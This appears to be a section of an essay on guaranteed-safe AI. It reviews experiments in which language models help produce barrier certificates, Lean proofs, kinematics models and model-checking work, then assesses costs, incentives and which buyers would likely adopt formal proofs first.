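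A firm can buy layers of protection one at a time, and each is useful even without the next, so layered protection is easier to sell than a complete guarantee. But it is weaker against the dangers that most worry Dalrymple and colleagues. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby rely increasingly on resilience, the ability to recover after something has gone wrong. They acknowledge that resilience doesn't directly apply to irreversible harm.

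### What AI has written so far

The most hopeful reply to Dickson is that AI will do the work that firms found too expensive. In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and expected this to make many safety applications possible. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proving but expected it to help little with models and specifications until it far surpassed human experts.

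The forecast about proving has held up. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* paper on machine-checked proofs at Mathematical Olympiad level, and by late 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of previously open research problems. But mathematics is the most favourable case. Once someone has stated a theorem precisely, a small program can check whether a proof is correct, and, unlike a closed-loop proof, it doesn't have to match a physical machine.

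#### Invariants and controllers

Recent experiments show AI's progress on the parts of a closed-loop proof that a computer can check. In several, a language model tries to find a barrier certificate, the kind of boundary that Toyota's group searched for. For the stopping car, that boundary is the line where the distance left equals the stopping distance.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could prove the safety of 100 small systems with one to eight variables. In 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100. It solved 90 when it could look up similar solved problems and try again after a checker showed it where an attempt failed. With the same help, GPT-4o went from 17 to 46. The checking software sometimes replaced difficult functions with approximations, so some of the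 90 results may be proofs about slightly different systems.

Cao and colleagues kept the exact conditions. In one of their examples, a point moving in a plane starts within 0.6 units of the centre and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and, as the boundary, a circle of radius 1 around the centre. Four things needed proof: the controller stays within its limits, every starting point lies inside the circle, every unsafe point lies outside it, and the motion on the circle always points inwards. Automatic solvers proved the first three. They could not prove the fourth, which involved a cosine, so the language model wrote a proof in Lean, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

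Their program proved 81 of 105 systems this way. It proved 40 of the 51 systems that at least one of five older methods could handle. Together, the older methods had found proofs for 19, and only 11 of those passed a check under the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues say that researchers have chosen standard test problems to suit their solvers rather than engineers' needs. To correct for this, they added larger and more complex systems, and their program proved 8 of the 14 they built from scratch.

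In the study that verified a reactor's cooling system, Kabra and colleagues also removed some of the starting assumptions and asked GPT-5 to work out the control rules and the conditions under which they are safe. It succeeded on four of the five problems, each within a budget of $10. This is closer to an engineer's job than proving a finished design safe, because a firm often doesn't know under which conditions its controller is safe. The researchers still supplied the equations of motion.

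#### Models of the physics

Fewer experiments test whether AI can write the equations. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, gave language models 20 hard undergraduate word problems about motion and asked them to translate each into a formal model that KeYmaera X could read. Counting the best of five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70%, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. The best attempts at the six problems that no language model solved may have been right, but were too complicated for the checking program. Newer AI models would presumably do better.

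The researchers judged each model by whether it led to the textbook's answer. In their running example, a point covers half a distance at one speed and the rest at two others, and the task is to find its average speed. One plausible model let every stage last no time at all, so any average speed counted as correct. This check exposed the error and also showed that the textbook's answer holds only under assumptions the book never stated, for instance that the distance isn't zero.

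An engineer with a new brake has no textbook answer to compare against, so they couldn't pick the best of five attempts this way. Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with measurements from test runs. That is sound advice, but it is the same expensive work that firms already do when they calibrate a simulator.

#### Requirements

Requirements have received less attention, although they caused most of the trouble at Ford. Luitel, Nejati and Sabetzadeh (2024), in *Requirements-driven Slicing of Simulink Models Using LLMs*, had GPT-4 pick out the blocks of a Simulink diagram that matter for a given requirement. They tested each selection by running the reduced diagram and comparing it with the original. This could save an assessor a lot of reading, but the requirement must already be clear.

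Dolog, Larsen and colleagues' *UPPAAi* (2026) lets users of the model checker UPPAAL ask a language model to build, explain and correct models in conversation, while UPPAAL does the verifying. The language model also suggested useful features that nobody had asked about. The tool's own developers ran seven case studies, which can show that this works but not how often. The case studies suggest that AI can reduce the expertise needed to get started.

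#### Comparing a model with working software

Someone also has to measure how often the real system stays within the model used in the proof. Ishii (2026) did this for Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. Ishii wrote the model by hand, without a language model, adapting an earlier one for a ground robot. The earlier proofs relied on features that KeYmaera X no longer has, so Ishii had to prove everything again, which is a small example of the upkeep that worries firms.

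The proof shows that the car comes close to the next point on its planned path at roughly the right speed, but it does not cover collisions. Ishii ran Autoware on 163 simulated trips and checked several thousand short stretches of driving against the model's conditions, allowing errors of up to 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second. The car met all the conditions and reached the point in 84% of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. With a distance tolerance of 5 centimetres, the figures were 64% and 44%.

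Whenever the proof's conditions held, the car reached the point, so the proof was reliable where it applied. It gave no assurance for the remaining stretches. Its coverage shrank as the simulation became more realistic and the tolerance tighter, much as the guarantees for Toyota's engine weakened with each more detailed model. Even the detailed simulator only approximates driving on a real road.

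None of these experiments compared an AI-written model with measurements from a machine. In most of them, the researchers supplied the equations, so there was no AI-written model to check. An AI agent with access to a test track or a factory's records could probably do some of this checking by planning experiments and fitting models to the data. Until someone tries this, the evidence supports Omohundro's view of proofs but doesn't resolve Dickson's doubts about models.

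### The five explanations, with AI added

AI affects each of the usual explanations for why closed-loop proofs are rare differently, and guaranteed-safe AI adds difficulties of its own. The table entries are judgements based on the cases and experiments.

| Explanation | Does AI ease it? | Does guaranteed-safe AI make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Partly. AI can draft equations, but someone has to compare them with the machine | Yes, greatly, if the model must include how people respond |
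| Expertise | Largely for invariants and proofs, less for judging models and requirements | Somewhat, because few people could judge so broad a model |
| Tool limits | Partly. AI has proved things that solvers could not, but on small models | Yes for large models, though checking only the AI's output avoids analysing the neural network |
| Certification credit | Not directly, because regulators write the rules | Perhaps not. Rules for AI are still unsettled, and the usual tests are weaker evidence for neural networks |
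| Cost against benefit | Yes for proving and upkeep, less for modelling | Mixed. The model costs more, but the proof may prevent larger losses |

The modelling row matters most, because a society is larger than an engine and also changes in response to the system. Toyota can run an engine on a test bench, repeat the run and measure the error, and the engine responds to the same inputs in the same way whatever controller Toyota tries next. But if drivers learn that automated cars always give way, more of them will cut in, and a model based on traffic from before the cars were introduced will be wrong.

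Dalrymple and colleagues' remedy is to allow for a whole set of possible human behaviours. This works when a modest set is enough, as in Mobileye's rule for following another car, but much less well for advice. If a verifier allows for readers doing anything with a message, it has to reject every message. If it allows only for sensible behaviour, it leaves out the people most likely to cause harm.

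Costs and benefits also fall on different people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure would cost the public £10 billion and the developer £200 million, and that a £5 million proof would lower the chance of that failure by one percentage point. The proof is worth £100 million to the public but only £2 million to the developer, who will sensibly decline it. This gap widens as the danger grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. For the dangers that motivate guaranteed-safe AI, private demand is therefore likely to fall well short of a proof's value to the public. ACAS X had the same split between costs and benefits, and a public body paid for its proof.

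AI could also reduce demand for proofs by improving the alternatives. Language models already suggest good inputs for some falsification problems. If AI makes finding faults much cheaper, tests will catch more of them, leaving fewer that only a proof would catch. A firm that doesn't face attackers may reasonably spend the money it saves on better tests.

### Which buyers would come first

The table allows predictions about buyers, each of which depends on something that may or may not happen.

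If AI keeps improving faster at proving than at modelling the physical world, the first buyers will be organisations that run software under constant attack. The most likely are cloud providers, makers of operating systems and AI companies that need to contain their own models, because attackers make rare faults expensive for them and verifying their software doesn't require modelling people or physical machinery. This prediction assumes the least change from current practice, since Amazon already uses proofs to check access rules. But these customers would be buying software verification, not the full guaranteed-safe AI proposal.

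If AI also becomes good at building and testing physical models, the next buyers should be operators of closed, well-measured processes, such as battery stores, chemical plants and refrigerated warehouses. They can compare a model with their own sensor records, they often run many copies of the same equipment, and few outsiders interfere. Operators that can accept a wide safety margin should buy before those with tight tolerances, so a refrigerated warehouse would probably buy before an engine maker. HASH's interviews with drug companies suggest that difficulty getting access to data would delay even these buyers.

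If regulators accept a proof of a fallback controller in place of repeated tests after each software update, developers of automated cars and drones would have a reason to pay for one. They would be buying something close to Bloomfield and Rushby's innermost layer, with ordinary tests and monitoring around it.

If governments require guarantees for the most capable AI systems, or make developers liable for a large share of the harm those systems cause, AI companies would need proofs that go beyond containment. They would probably begin with outputs that have a precise specification, such as programs, chip designs or power grid schedules. Providers of general-purpose assistants would be the last to adopt such proofs under any of these conditions, because their product is advice to the public, and guaranteeing its safety would require a model of how people act on it.
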